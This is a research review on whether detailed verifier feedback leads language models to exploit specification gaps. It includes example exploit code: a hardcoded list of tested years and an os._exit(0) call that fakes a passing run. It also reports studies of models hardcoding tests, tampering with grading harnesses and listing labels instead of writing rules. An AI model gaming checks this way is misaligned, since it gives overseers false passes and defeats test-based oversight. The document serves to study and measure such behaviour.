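# Does Richer Verifier Feedback Teach Models to Exploit Gaps in the Specification?

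## What does a verifier tell a model, and what is a gap in a specification?

A verifier is a program that checks a language model's output. A test suite runs the model's code and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof is valid, and a plan validator simulates a plan to see whether it reaches its goal. Developers use verifiers while a model works, so that it can correct itself, and during training, where the verdict becomes the reward. Some verifiers return only pass or fail, while others return a score, a failing test or a long error message. The detail often helps models solve tasks, but it may also show them how to pass the check without doing what the person who set the task wanted. The stakes are highest in programming because, according to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents now produce more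 code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the main form of oversight.

### One function and four tests

Suppose the intended task is to write a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, every fourth year is a leap year, except century years not divisible by 400. The verifier runs four tests, which require the function to return True for 2024 and 2000 and False for 2023 and 1900. These four requirements are the specification, which here means what the verifier checks, although many papers use the word for the written instructions. Here are three programs that a model might submit.

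```python
# A: the calendar rule
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

# B: a list of the tested leap years
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)

# C: ends the run before any test starts
import os
os._exit(0)
```

Program A is correct. Program B gives the right answer for all four tested years but the wrong one for every untested leap year, such as 2020 and 2028. Program C has no leap-year logic. It quits with the exit code that means success, so a test runner that checks only the exit code will report a pass.

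B and C are exploits, meaning wrong outputs that pass the verifier through a gap. A gap is any difference between the specification and the intended task that lets a wrong output pass. The literature also calls this reward hacking or specification gaming. The definition ignores motive, so B would be an exploit even if the model wrote it out of honest confusion. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) also calls any accepted but incorrect response a hack. Other papers use narrower definitions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that makes cheating easy, counts hardcoded answers as reward hacking but puts rough heuristics that happen to satisfy the tests in a separate class. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

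### Three kinds of gap

Program B passes because nobody tested 2020. This is a coverage gap, meaning that the verifier checks only some inputs or properties. Such gaps are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accept 15.3% of the sampled programs that a larger test suite rejects. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, an attacker allowed repeated tries found a patch that passed despite being known to be incorrect for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

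Now suppose the test author forgot the century rule and wrote that 1900 should give True. Program A fails, while the cruder `year % 4 == 0` passes all four tests. This is a wrong requirement, meaning a test or formal statement that doesn't match what its author meant. More tests by the same mistaken author would not help. Formal proofs have the same problem, since a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written.

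OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems in which 35.5% had tests that enforced particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. The auditors chose problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, so the figure is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole. The tests are too narrow because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, tests in a pull request exist to validate one specific change. They were not written to define the task for someone unfamiliar with it.

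Overly strict tests mainly reject correct answers. This does not by itself let wrong answers pass, but it can leave a model no honest way to pass. Nine of the 154 problems in *EvilGenie* have tests that contradict the problem text or accept only one of several valid answers. OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded test cases on four of those nine problems and on one of the other 145. The difference is large, though nine problems is a tiny sample.

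Program C uses a checker flaw, meaning that the checking software itself can accept what it should reject. Such a flaw can exist without sabotage, as in a mathematics checker Gupta and Joshi mention that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. But coding agents often have write access to the system that grades them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the team behind the Qwen models, found that one model tampered with the evaluation harness in 8.25% of its attempts on its training tasks. Those attempts passed less often than average (41% against 60%), which suggests that the team's earlier hardening of the environment had removed much of the benefit of tampering.

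### Levels of feedback

The incorrect program `return year % 4 == 0` passes three of the original four tests and fails on 1900. What the model learns from this failure depends on the verifier's feedback.

| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No reply |
| Pass/fail | Fail |
| Score | 3 of 4 tests passed |
| Names of failing tests | `test_century` failed |
| Counterexample with expected output | For 1900 the function returned True; the expected value is False |
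| Full error text | The same, with the file, the line number and the failed assertion |
| Source of the tests | The test file, with all four years and their expected answers |

Pass/fail is binary feedback, and every row below it counts as detailed feedback. Binary feedback carries at most one bit per attempt. A score out of four has five possible values, or at most about 2.3 bits, and a list of which tests failed has sixteen, or at most four bits. The counterexample adds a specific year and its correct answer. From this, a model can infer the century rule, or it can add the line `if year == 1900: return False`, which passes all four tests but leaves 1800 and 2100 wrong. To write Program B, a model also needs the answers for tests that the crude program already passes, so it would have to see the test file or collect counterexamples over several rounds.

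Real systems don't always fit neatly into the table's levels. A test named `test_1900_is_not_leap` gives away its input at the fourth level, while a bare assertion may give no detail about a failure. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* that the Java checks in their benchmark revealed only pass or fail. They had to convert the checks to a proper testing framework before failures carried any detail. An agent that can open the test file is at the last level, whatever the runner prints.

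Published studies often leave the level unclear. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a benchmark contains, what the model sees at the start, what feedback it gets while it works, and what the evaluator withholds. The same test suite can be feedback in one experiment and a hidden check in another. In six of the ten experimental settings the paper examined, it was unclear whether the system could read arbitrary files in the repository.

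Detailed feedback helps less than one might expect, at least when older models make a single repair to a short program. Lalonde and colleagues compared the message "The code is wrong. Please fix it." with real test output on 394 Python tasks. Test output raised the repair rate from 57.5% to 60.4% for GPT-4o and from 62.5% to 66.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), which Lalonde and colleagues were replicating, a mixture of feedback types did best, averaging 63.6% compared with 57.9% for test output alone. Both studies count a repair as successful if it passes the task's unit tests, so the repair rates don't distinguish general fixes from those that only fit the tests.

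### Three uses of the same reply

The simplest way to use the verifier's reply is to show it to the model and let the model try again. The model's weights don't change, so anything it inferred about the year 1900 is lost when the session ends.

The second use turns the reply into a reward that updates the weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes several attempts at each task, the verifier scores each one, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

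$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. Suppose a group contains program A, program B, the crude program and one that crashes. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantages are therefore about +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update reinforces the correct program and the list of tested years equally.

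If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing when all four pass. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail every attempt in a group of eight about 92% of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the dead zone. On its set of hard problems, standard GRPO solved only about 35% within sixteen attempts. The learning signal disappears because GRPO subtracts the group mean; binary feedback alone would not cause this. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed threshold, so a failure always scores −1 and an all-fail group still pushes the model away from what it tried. Partial credit, a reward that grows with the share of checks passed, can also break the tie, because the crude program would score 0.75 and the crash 0.

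The third use makes the text itself a training target. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) has the model write an answer and receive feedback, such as an error message. The same model then scores every token of the original answer again with the message in its context, and training moves its probabilities without the message towards those with it. This corrects particular tokens, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer one number. On competitive programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy against 41.2% for GRPO. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to give its corrected second answer on the first try, or to predict the critique. It also reports that ordinary reinforcement learning over both tries improved the second answer but barely changed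 the first, so a model can get better at using feedback without needing it any less. With either method, the target depends on which answers the model favours when it has the feedback. If the message about 1900 makes the one-line special case more likely, that preference can pass into the weights.

### How researchers measure exploits

Pass rates cannot reveal exploits, because programs A and B receive identical verdicts. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that if a verifier never rejects a correct answer, the full training record (prompts, responses, verdicts, gradients) looks statistically the same whether every accepted response is correct or some are wrong. Detecting exploits requires outside information about the intended task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes that earlier studies inferred exploits from hidden tests, probes or anecdote because they did not have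 the true reward of individual attempts.

Hidden tests are the easiest source of evidence. If the evaluator hides the tests for 2020, 2028, 2100 and 2019, program B passes all the visible tests and half of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues measure gaming by this difference in pass rates, using hidden tests that combine features the visible tests check one at a time. The programs they exposed this way included a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. They treat any positive difference as gaming, which seems too strong, since a program written in good faith would also show a difference if it broke when its features interacted. Weaker models showed larger differences, which lack of skill would explain equally well. Hidden tests also miss some bad solutions. In *EvilGenie*, three of Claude Code's solutions passed both visible and hidden tests without solving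 the problem in general.

A second approach makes tests impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests to contradict the written task, so any pass is an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead leaves the task solvable, but plants known weaknesses and automatically flags their use, so it can count only the exploits that its designers thought of.

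The remaining option is an audit, in which a person or another model reads the output. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and gave a main reason for each one they would send back. A change that fails at its core function is an exploit in the sense above, but one that merely has ugly code is not. Model judges are cheaper than human reviewers. The best ones in *EvilGenie* made no mistakes on the unambiguous problems, but the data included only twelve confirmed cases, and people checked only a sample of the solutions that no detector had flagged.

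### Counting exploits, or their share

Any of these methods gives both the number of exploits per hundred attempts and the share of accepted answers that are exploits. Moya and colleagues write $p$ for the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and $q$ for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so exploits occur at the rate $p \times q$. Better feedback usually raises $p$, so the number of exploits can grow even when their share shrinks.

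In an invented example, 20 of 100 attempts pass when the verifier gives pass/fail replies, and 8 of those are exploits, a share of 40%. When it gives counterexamples, 60 of 100 pass and 12 of those are exploits, a share of 20%. Exploits have risen by half, but a passing answer is now half as likely to be wrong, and correct answers have gone from 12 to 48. The same experiment could therefore be reported as showing more reward hacking or more reliable answers. Someone deciding whether to trust a passing answer needs the share, while someone worried about tampering needs the count, because each instance does damage.

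Few papers report enough to work out both, but *The Verification Horizon* does. Across three software benchmarks, its model passed cleanly on an average of 40.2% of attempts and passed using a suspicious shortcut on another 28.6%, so about 42% of its passes were suspect. After training with a monitor that penalised such shortcuts, suspect passes fell to 0.6% of attempts, or about 1% of all passes. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, but clean passes rose to 60.5%. However, the same monitor was used to measure the shortcuts, so a pass using one it failed to recognise would count as clean.

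## Why might detailed feedback expose gaps, and why might it close them?

A counterexample such as the year 1900 can prompt either a general fix or a special case, and two bodies of theory lead to opposite expectations about which will follow. In the statistics of reused data, every reply lets the next program depend a little more on the particular tests. In program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification, a failing input is the most useful reply a verifier can give, because it rules out wrong programs. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the statistical argument concerns a fixed set of tests, while the synthesis argument relies on a verifier that can find another failing input for as long as one exists.

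### How replies leak the tests

Suppose someone draws $n$ test inputs independently at random from the inputs a program will receive in use, and records the right output for each. The program's test score is the share of these tests it passes. Its true score is its probability of giving the right output on a new input. Overfitting means the test score is higher than the true score.

If the program existed before the tests, the two scores are probably close. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance of a large difference:

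$$P(\text{test score} - \text{true score} > \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Once a model revises its program after feedback, the program depends on the tests and the inequality no longer applies directly. But the tests can influence the program only through the replies. If each reply carries $b$ bits, it has $2^b$ possible values, and $k$ replies have at most $2^{kb}$ possible sequences. Fix the model's random choices in advance, and each sequence leads to one definite program. One could therefore list all $2^{kb}$ possible final programs before drawing any tests, and Hoeffding's inequality holds for each program on the list. The chance that at least one of them overfits by more than $\varepsilon$ is no greater than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which is $2^{kb}e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to an allowed chance of failure $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$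 gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{kb\ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-d$, the final program's test score exceeds its true score by at most this amount. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general form of the union-bound argument. The argument needs no assumption about how the model uses the replies, so it holds whether or not the model is trying to game the tests.

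For 200 tests, ten replies and a 5% chance of failure, the limits are as follows.

| What each reply gives | Bits per reply | Largest gap between test score and true score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | At most 1 | 0.12 |
| Any one-bit answer, such as "better" or "not better" | 1 | 0.16 |
| The number of one failing test | 7.6 | 0.37 |
| The results of all 200 tests | 200 | No guarantee |

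The formula gives 1.86 in the bottom row, which is useless because scores run only from 0 to 1. The top row is lower than the second because its sessions end at the first pass, so every earlier reply is "fail". Ten submissions therefore allow only ten possible histories, and so ten candidate programs instead of 1,024, and $\ln 10$ replaces $10 \ln 2$ in the formula.

We can calculate a tighter bound for a program that passes all 200 tests. A program that is wrong on 2.6% of inputs has about a 0.5% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the chance that at least one of ten such programs passes is at most about 5%. With pass/fail feedback, we can therefore be 95% confident that a passing program is wrong on at most about 2.6% of inputs. If each reply gives the number of a failing test, that limit rises to more than 20%.

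A longer message doesn't necessarily leak more about the tests. A compiler error may run to several pages, but it doesn't increase the number of possible histories if the compiler would print the same text whatever the tests were. A short counterexample can leak more than the table suggests, because it reveals the test's contents as well as its number. If the input is an arbitrary 32-bit integer, each reply may carry 32 bits, and the limit after ten replies rises to 0.75.

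Binary feedback also leaks information about the tests if there is enough of it. About 570 one-bit replies on the same 200 tests raise the formula's limit to 1. This matters for training, where a model may attempt a task many times and each verdict leaves a trace in the weights. The formula does not account for how partial credit changes the behaviour that training favours, which is the subject of reward-shaping theory.

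### Rationing the replies

Adaptive data analysis studies repeated, feedback-driven use of the same data. Its main practical lesson is that a test set lasts longer when its answers reveal less about it. Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, Thresholdout, for an analyst who has training data and a second dataset held back. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a model's accuracy. If its values on the two datasets are close, the analyst receives only a confirmation. If they differ, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. The holdout can answer a number of queries exponential in its size, provided the analyst overfits at most a quadratic number of times. The noise makes each answer nearly independent of any single data point, so even a long answer can be safe.

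Machine-learning competitions have the same problem. Competitors submit predictions, see a score on a public leaderboard and try again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a rule that reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one reported. The loss is the share of wrong answers, and the organiser chooses a step size $\eta$.

1. Set the best loss so far to infinity.
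2. Compute the new submission's loss on the hidden data.
3. If this loss is lower than the best so far by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and store it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, leave the best unchanged.
5. Report the best loss and return to step 2 for the next submission.

With 200 hidden tests and a step of 0.05, a program that fails 62 tests has a loss of 0.31, which the Ladder reports as 0.30. A revision that fails 58 tests has a loss of 0.29, but the reported loss stays at 0.30, so the competitor can't tell whether the change helped or did harm. A third version that fails 41 tests lowers the reported loss to 0.20. Each reported improvement is at least 0.05, so the report can change only about twenty times, however many programs the competitor submits.

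Blum and Hardt also described an attack that badly misleads an ordinary leaderboard. A competitor submits random sets of yes/no guesses, keeps the sets that score better than half, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answer is no better than chance on new data, yet it scores noticeably better than chance on the leaderboard. The attack uses only one bit per submission, whether the score is above or below one half. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the leaderboard of the competition platform Kaggle soon gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's scores had only a small bias. An all-or-nothing test verdict would be much harder to attack this way, because nearly every random submission would get the same reply.

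The guarantee depends on tracking which participant makes each query. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of samples needed to maintain it grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. Several coding agents that query one test suite and pool what they learn would presumably weaken the guarantee in the same way.

### Does the worst case happen?

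The bound is an upper limit, so a figure of 0.37 is the most overfitting the replies allow, not a forecast. It also depends on assumptions that real test suites often break. Developers mostly write tests by hand instead of sampling them at random, an agent may be able to open the test file, and a model may have seen the tests in its training data. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to rules that an agent stores for later use, and adds a correction for tests that come from the wrong distribution. If the probability of every event differs by at most $\rho$ between the tests' distribution and real use, the risk grows by at most $\rho$. This kind of correction doesn't help when a requirement is wrong, because the true score in the formula is also measured against the test author's expected outputs.

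*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves that an attacker can overfit at the rate the bound allows even with one-bit replies. The attacker sorts inputs into groups by some visible feature, such as the last two digits of a year. For each pair of groups, the attacker submits a program that does well on one group and badly on the other, and asks whether it beats a neutral program. The answer reveals which group contains more of the tests. The attacker then writes a program that does well on the group with more tests in each pair and badly on the other. The true score stays the same because the gains and losses cancel, but the test score rises with the square root of the ratio of leaked bits to tests.

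Language models can produce something similar without instructions to cheat. Gallego had three of them speed up programs for graphics processors, with feedback on speed and correctness for each tested configuration. Of 53 improvements, 16 failed to carry over to a configuration held back until the end, and an audit attributed 14 of these to some form of overfitting. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 had a fast branch for a parameter value that all the tested configurations shared. It ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting code on those configurations, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one. Every run used detailed feedback, so we can't tell from these figures whether the detail caused the failures. With about three tested configurations per task, the bound gives no guarantee even when feedback is limited to one bit per round.

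A smaller experiment in the same paper does isolate the effect of disclosure. Three task descriptions had named the held-out configuration by mistake, and four winning programs contained special branches for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and ran the tasks again, all four branches disappeared, and one model's result on the held-out configuration dropped from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 times. However, the share of programs that passed the held-out check stayed flat, so the disclosure affected how some programs passed more than it affected the number that passed.

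Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found little danger in more detailed feedback. Their agents trained machine-learning models on eight datasets and received either a numerical validation score or a single bit indicating whether the latest model beat the best so far. Neither kind of feedback produced noticeable overfitting, and the one-bit agents matched or slightly beat the others on held-out data for all eight datasets. They favour the explanation that good strategies in this field can be described briefly. Given a description of at most 32 tokens, a fresh agent with no access to the validation data could match the original agent at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

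The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the data from the effect of pressure to exploit it, because the access and the instructions changed together and some tasks also had smaller or noisier validation sets. The main experiment used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, far more than the number of tests in most suites for a single programming task. Its result is therefore reassuring about scores on large datasets, but I would not extend it to counterexamples from a suite of twenty tests.

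### How counterexamples remove wrong programs

The opposing argument starts from the fact that a bare "no" reveals little. Suppose 20 switches control a lamp, and the hidden rule lists required positions, such as "switch 3 on and switch 8 off". A learner proposes a complete rule, and a teacher accepts or rejects it. Angluin (1988) proved in *Queries and Concept Learning* that if rejections carry no further information, the learner may need $2^{20}-1$ proposals, or 1,048,575. The rule might require one exact setting of all the switches, and each rejected guess eliminates only one such setting.

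With counterexamples, the learner needs at most 41 proposals. It starts by requiring every switch to be both on and off, a rule under which the lamp never lights. The teacher replies with a setting that lights it. The learner deletes every requirement that this setting violates and proposes what remains. After each reply, the learner deletes at least one requirement and never a correct one, so it soon reaches the right rule. For the wider class of rules that Angluin considered, with $n$ switches and clauses of up to $k$ conditions, the learner needs at most $(2n+1)^k$ proposals.

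Not every counterexample is this useful. Suppose the lamp lights for one exact setting and the learner may propose only exact settings. An unhelpful teacher can answer each wrong guess with the guess itself, which rules out only that setting, so the learner may have to try every one. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, show that a teacher avoids this problem by picking at random among the settings where the guess and the truth disagree. There are only two such settings, the guess and the correct one, so each wrong guess has an even chance of revealing the answer.

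The expected output matters as well. Braverman and colleagues proved that if a reply contains the failing input but not the right answer, the number of proposals needed can grow by a factor of about $m \log m$, where $m$ is the number of possible answers. A leap-year function has only two possible answers, so learning that it was wrong for 1900 reveals the correct one. For a function that returns a price or a date, leaving out the expected value makes the task much harder. It also gives a model less to hardcode, so it should slow down both honest repair and exploitation.

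Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) uses this kind of exchange to write programs. A synthesiser proposes a program that fits all the examples collected so far. A verifier checks it against a formal specification for every possible input and returns a failing input if there is one. The synthesiser adds this input to its examples and tries again. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, show that when the set of candidate programs is finite, CEGIS needs at least as many counterexamples as the set's teaching dimension. This is the number of examples that even an ideal teacher would need to single out the hardest program in the set. They also found that returning the smallest counterexample instead of an arbitrary one doesn't enlarge the range of programs CEGIS can find.

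CEGIS has no coverage gap if its verifier checks every input. Theorists can therefore assume that counterexamples only help, because a program that merely handles the latest one will fail on another.

### When the model patches each case

Suppose the verifier instead checks `return year % 4 == 0` on every year from 1 to 10,000. The program is wrong for the 75 century years that are not multiples of 400. A model that adds a special case for each counterexample needs 75 patches, while one that works out the century rule needs one revision. With a limit of ten attempts, only the general solution can pass. With the original four tests, the special case for 1900 passes at once and the feedback stops. The same message therefore favours the general rule over the patch only when the verifier checks the larger set of years.

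Even with a complete verifier, a learner can make slow progress. The course notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis* point out that CEGIS can fail when each counterexample eliminates only a few candidates. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) proves that the potential for overfitting also grows with the expressiveness of the grammar, the set of program forms available to the synthesiser. A grammar without constants could not express a special case for 1900. Language models usually write in general-purpose languages, which offer many ways to list exceptions, although a model may still tend towards the general rule because its training data contained many similar rules. Which tendency is stronger is an empirical question, and there are signs of both. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) found that counterexamples helped models learn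 text patterns, but that the models often fitted the counterexamples too narrowly.

Automated program repair has long produced patches that pass the tests without correctly fixing the bug. A typical tool locates a fault by looking for lines that run more often in failing tests than in passing ones, then keeps a patch if all the tests pass. *Automatic Programming* (2024) gives the example of a program that classifies triangles, with one test for an invalid triangle, one for an equilateral, three for isosceles triangles and one for a scalene. The repair tool can replace a faulty condition with an unknown and work out whether it must be true or false in each test. Many conditions meet those six requirements, including one that only checks for the side lengths used in the tests.

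According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024), developers spend so much effort filtering out overfitted patches by hand that repair tools can make debugging slower overall. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) still lists overfitting to test suites as a persistent risk, along with patches that suppress a symptom without fixing the fault. This history doesn't settle whether detailed feedback makes the problem worse, because the tools use detailed feedback to find the fault but accept a patch if it simply passes the tests, and that acceptance rule alone is enough to let an overfitted patch through.

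### Fresh tests and a wrong proxy

Drawing new tests for every attempt is a remedy for leaked tests but not for a wrong requirement, because the same author would repeat the error in each new batch. A method that learns efficiently from counterexamples would then reach the wrong program sooner.

Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, separated the two problems in a small simulation. An object moves a distance $a - ca^2$ when pushed with action $a$, and the goal is to land it within 0.06 of a target near 0.65. During the search, all scores come from a proxy for the true distance, a straight line fitted to gentle pushes of at most 0.3. When $c$ is 0, the proxy is nearly perfect. When $c$ is 0.35, it overestimates the effect of strong pushes, so a push predicted to move the object 0.65 moves it only about 0.53. In one condition the search reused the same 16 targets for every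 query, and in the other it drew 16 new ones each time.

After 256 adaptive queries with the wrong proxy, success according to the proxy exceeded true success by 40.8 percentage points with reused targets and by 41.9 with fresh ones. The 95% intervals, from 32 runs each, were roughly 25 to 54 and 26 to 55, so there is no sign that fresh targets helped. With the correct proxy, the gaps were 0.15 and 0.32 points. Ma and Wu measured the gaps on a grid of targets that the search had never used, so they reflect errors in the proxy rather than luck with particular targets.

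Luck also inflated the winning action's score. With the wrong proxy, its score during the search was higher than its proxy score on the separate grid by 11.5 points with reused targets and 19.3 with fresh ones. Fresh targets didn't remove this inflation, because a search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep a lucky one. An unbiased score requires another test of the winner after the search. The simulation is far simpler than any programming task, and its feedback was a score without failing cases or error messages. But the main result, that new samples from a mistaken specification repeat its mistakes, doesn't depend on those details.

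### What to expect from each kind of gap

Whether detailed feedback exposes or closes coverage gaps should depend on whether the verifier runs out of new counterexamples. On a small fixed test suite, showing a model the failing tests should increase the share of passing programs that fail hidden tests, compared with pass/fail replies over the same number of attempts. The increase should shrink as the suite grows. If the verifier instead searches all inputs for a new counterexample after every attempt, detailed feedback should reduce the share. An experiment would contradict this prediction if showing the failing tests made no difference on small suites, or if the increase were as large with 2,000 tests as with 20.

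When a test is wrong, detailed feedback should lead to more exploits, however large the test suite is. For example, a model that follows the calendar's leap-year rule will keep failing a test that expects True for 1900. If the feedback is only "fail", the model has to guess why. A message with the expected value shows exactly which mistake to reproduce. This prediction would be less credible if models passed deliberately wrong tests equally often under both kinds of feedback, or if they mostly used the detail to report the error instead of satisfying the test.

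The number of tests and the bits leaked about them should hardly matter for exploits of checker flaws, since a program that exits before the tests start can pass whatever they contain. Detailed feedback should increase these exploits only when it reveals how the checker works, for example through a file path in an error trace or a message about exit codes. Counterexamples alone should leave the rate unchanged, or lower it by making it easier to pass honestly. This prediction would be wrong if models tampered more after seeing only inputs and expected outputs.

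## Do models learn to exploit gaps from pass or fail alone?

Any effect of detailed feedback comes on top of what a model learns from pass or fail alone. When researchers use little more than pass or fail as the training reward, the results range from no measurable growth in exploits to exploits in 96% of answers. How often the model produces the exploit before training and whether the same exploit works on many tasks seem to explain much of this variation.

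### Labels instead of a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a logical rule that explains the labels. A correct answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The verifier applies the model's rule to the trains and checks whether it produces the given labels. It doesn't compare the rule with a reference solution, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

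An answer that lists `eastbound(train0)`, `eastbound(train3)` and so on therefore passes without containing any rule. This is the same exploit as the list of tested leap years, but here the model doesn't have to discover the tested cases, because the puzzle contains them.

To expose such lists, Helff and colleagues check each answer again after renaming every train and car, leaving colours and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list fails because no train is called `train0` any more. They count an answer as an exploit if it passes the original check but fails the second.

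They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps (weight updates) each, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the renamed one. With the original check as the reward, the model's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. If each answer earns either full marks or nothing, roughly 35% of answers were exploits. With the renamed check as the reward, the difference stayed near zero throughout. They ran each version only once, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit the original check, but not how often this happens.

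Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles each. GPT-5 nano listed labels in 368 of them. On the hardest 250, it listed labels in 184 and solved only about 3% properly, so nearly all of its passing answers there were exploits. The full GPT-5 listed labels in four puzzles, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. Helff and colleagues attribute the pattern to RLVR, although they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The Olmo models are better evidence because their training is public. Olmo-3 32B never listed labels, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR in the same setup, listed them in 13 puzzles.

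### Rewarded bugs that did not spread

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a more ordinary coverage gap and fixed the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises from MBPP. The reward came either from the original tests, about three per exercise, or from an extended version called MBPP+, with about 105 per exercise. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps.

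The main result was null. On 292 exercises that neither group had trained on, the models trained with the larger suite finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

The weak tests rewarded some wrong code. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the MBPP+ tests and found that 48% were really wrong, so roughly 7% of all rewarded answers were exploits. But training didn't make exploits noticeably more common. The share of rewarded answers that failed MBPP+ was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, showed no growth either, even when Zhang trained them for 800 steps, though the 800-step Llama run could easily have missed a rise of about four points.

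Zhang also sampled the models before training and found that they already made most of the same mistakes. This suggests that the weak tests selected existing errors and that training didn't teach the models to seek them out.

The null result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises, and the kind of exploit may matter as much as the scale. In the largest recurring group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. A bug that happens to pass one exercise gets no reward on the next, but listing labels works on every train puzzle, so training can keep reinforcing it. This explanation fits both experiments, but neither tested it.

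### How a rare exploit takes hold

Suppose a model produces a certain exploit with probability $p$ on each attempt. A group of $G$ independent attempts contains at least one exploit with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

For $G = 16$, this is 1.6% when $p$ is 0.001 and 56% when $p$ is 0.05. Training usually covers many groups per step. With 16 groups, or 256 attempts, per step, the model with the lower rate would produce about 26 exploits in 100 steps even if its behaviour never changed, and the model with the higher rate would produce about 1,280.

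One successful exploit is enough for reinforcement to begin. If the exploit is the only pass in a group of 16 attempts, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of about +3.9. If eight of the 16 attempts pass, each pass gets only +1. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on tasks that the model can't otherwise solve.

But one success is not enough for an exploit to become common. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with another language model as the verifier. Some such judges have checker flaws that lead them to accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Only 19 of the trained model's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of 14 known patterns of this kind, and none of the patterns became common in three control runs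 of 300 steps.

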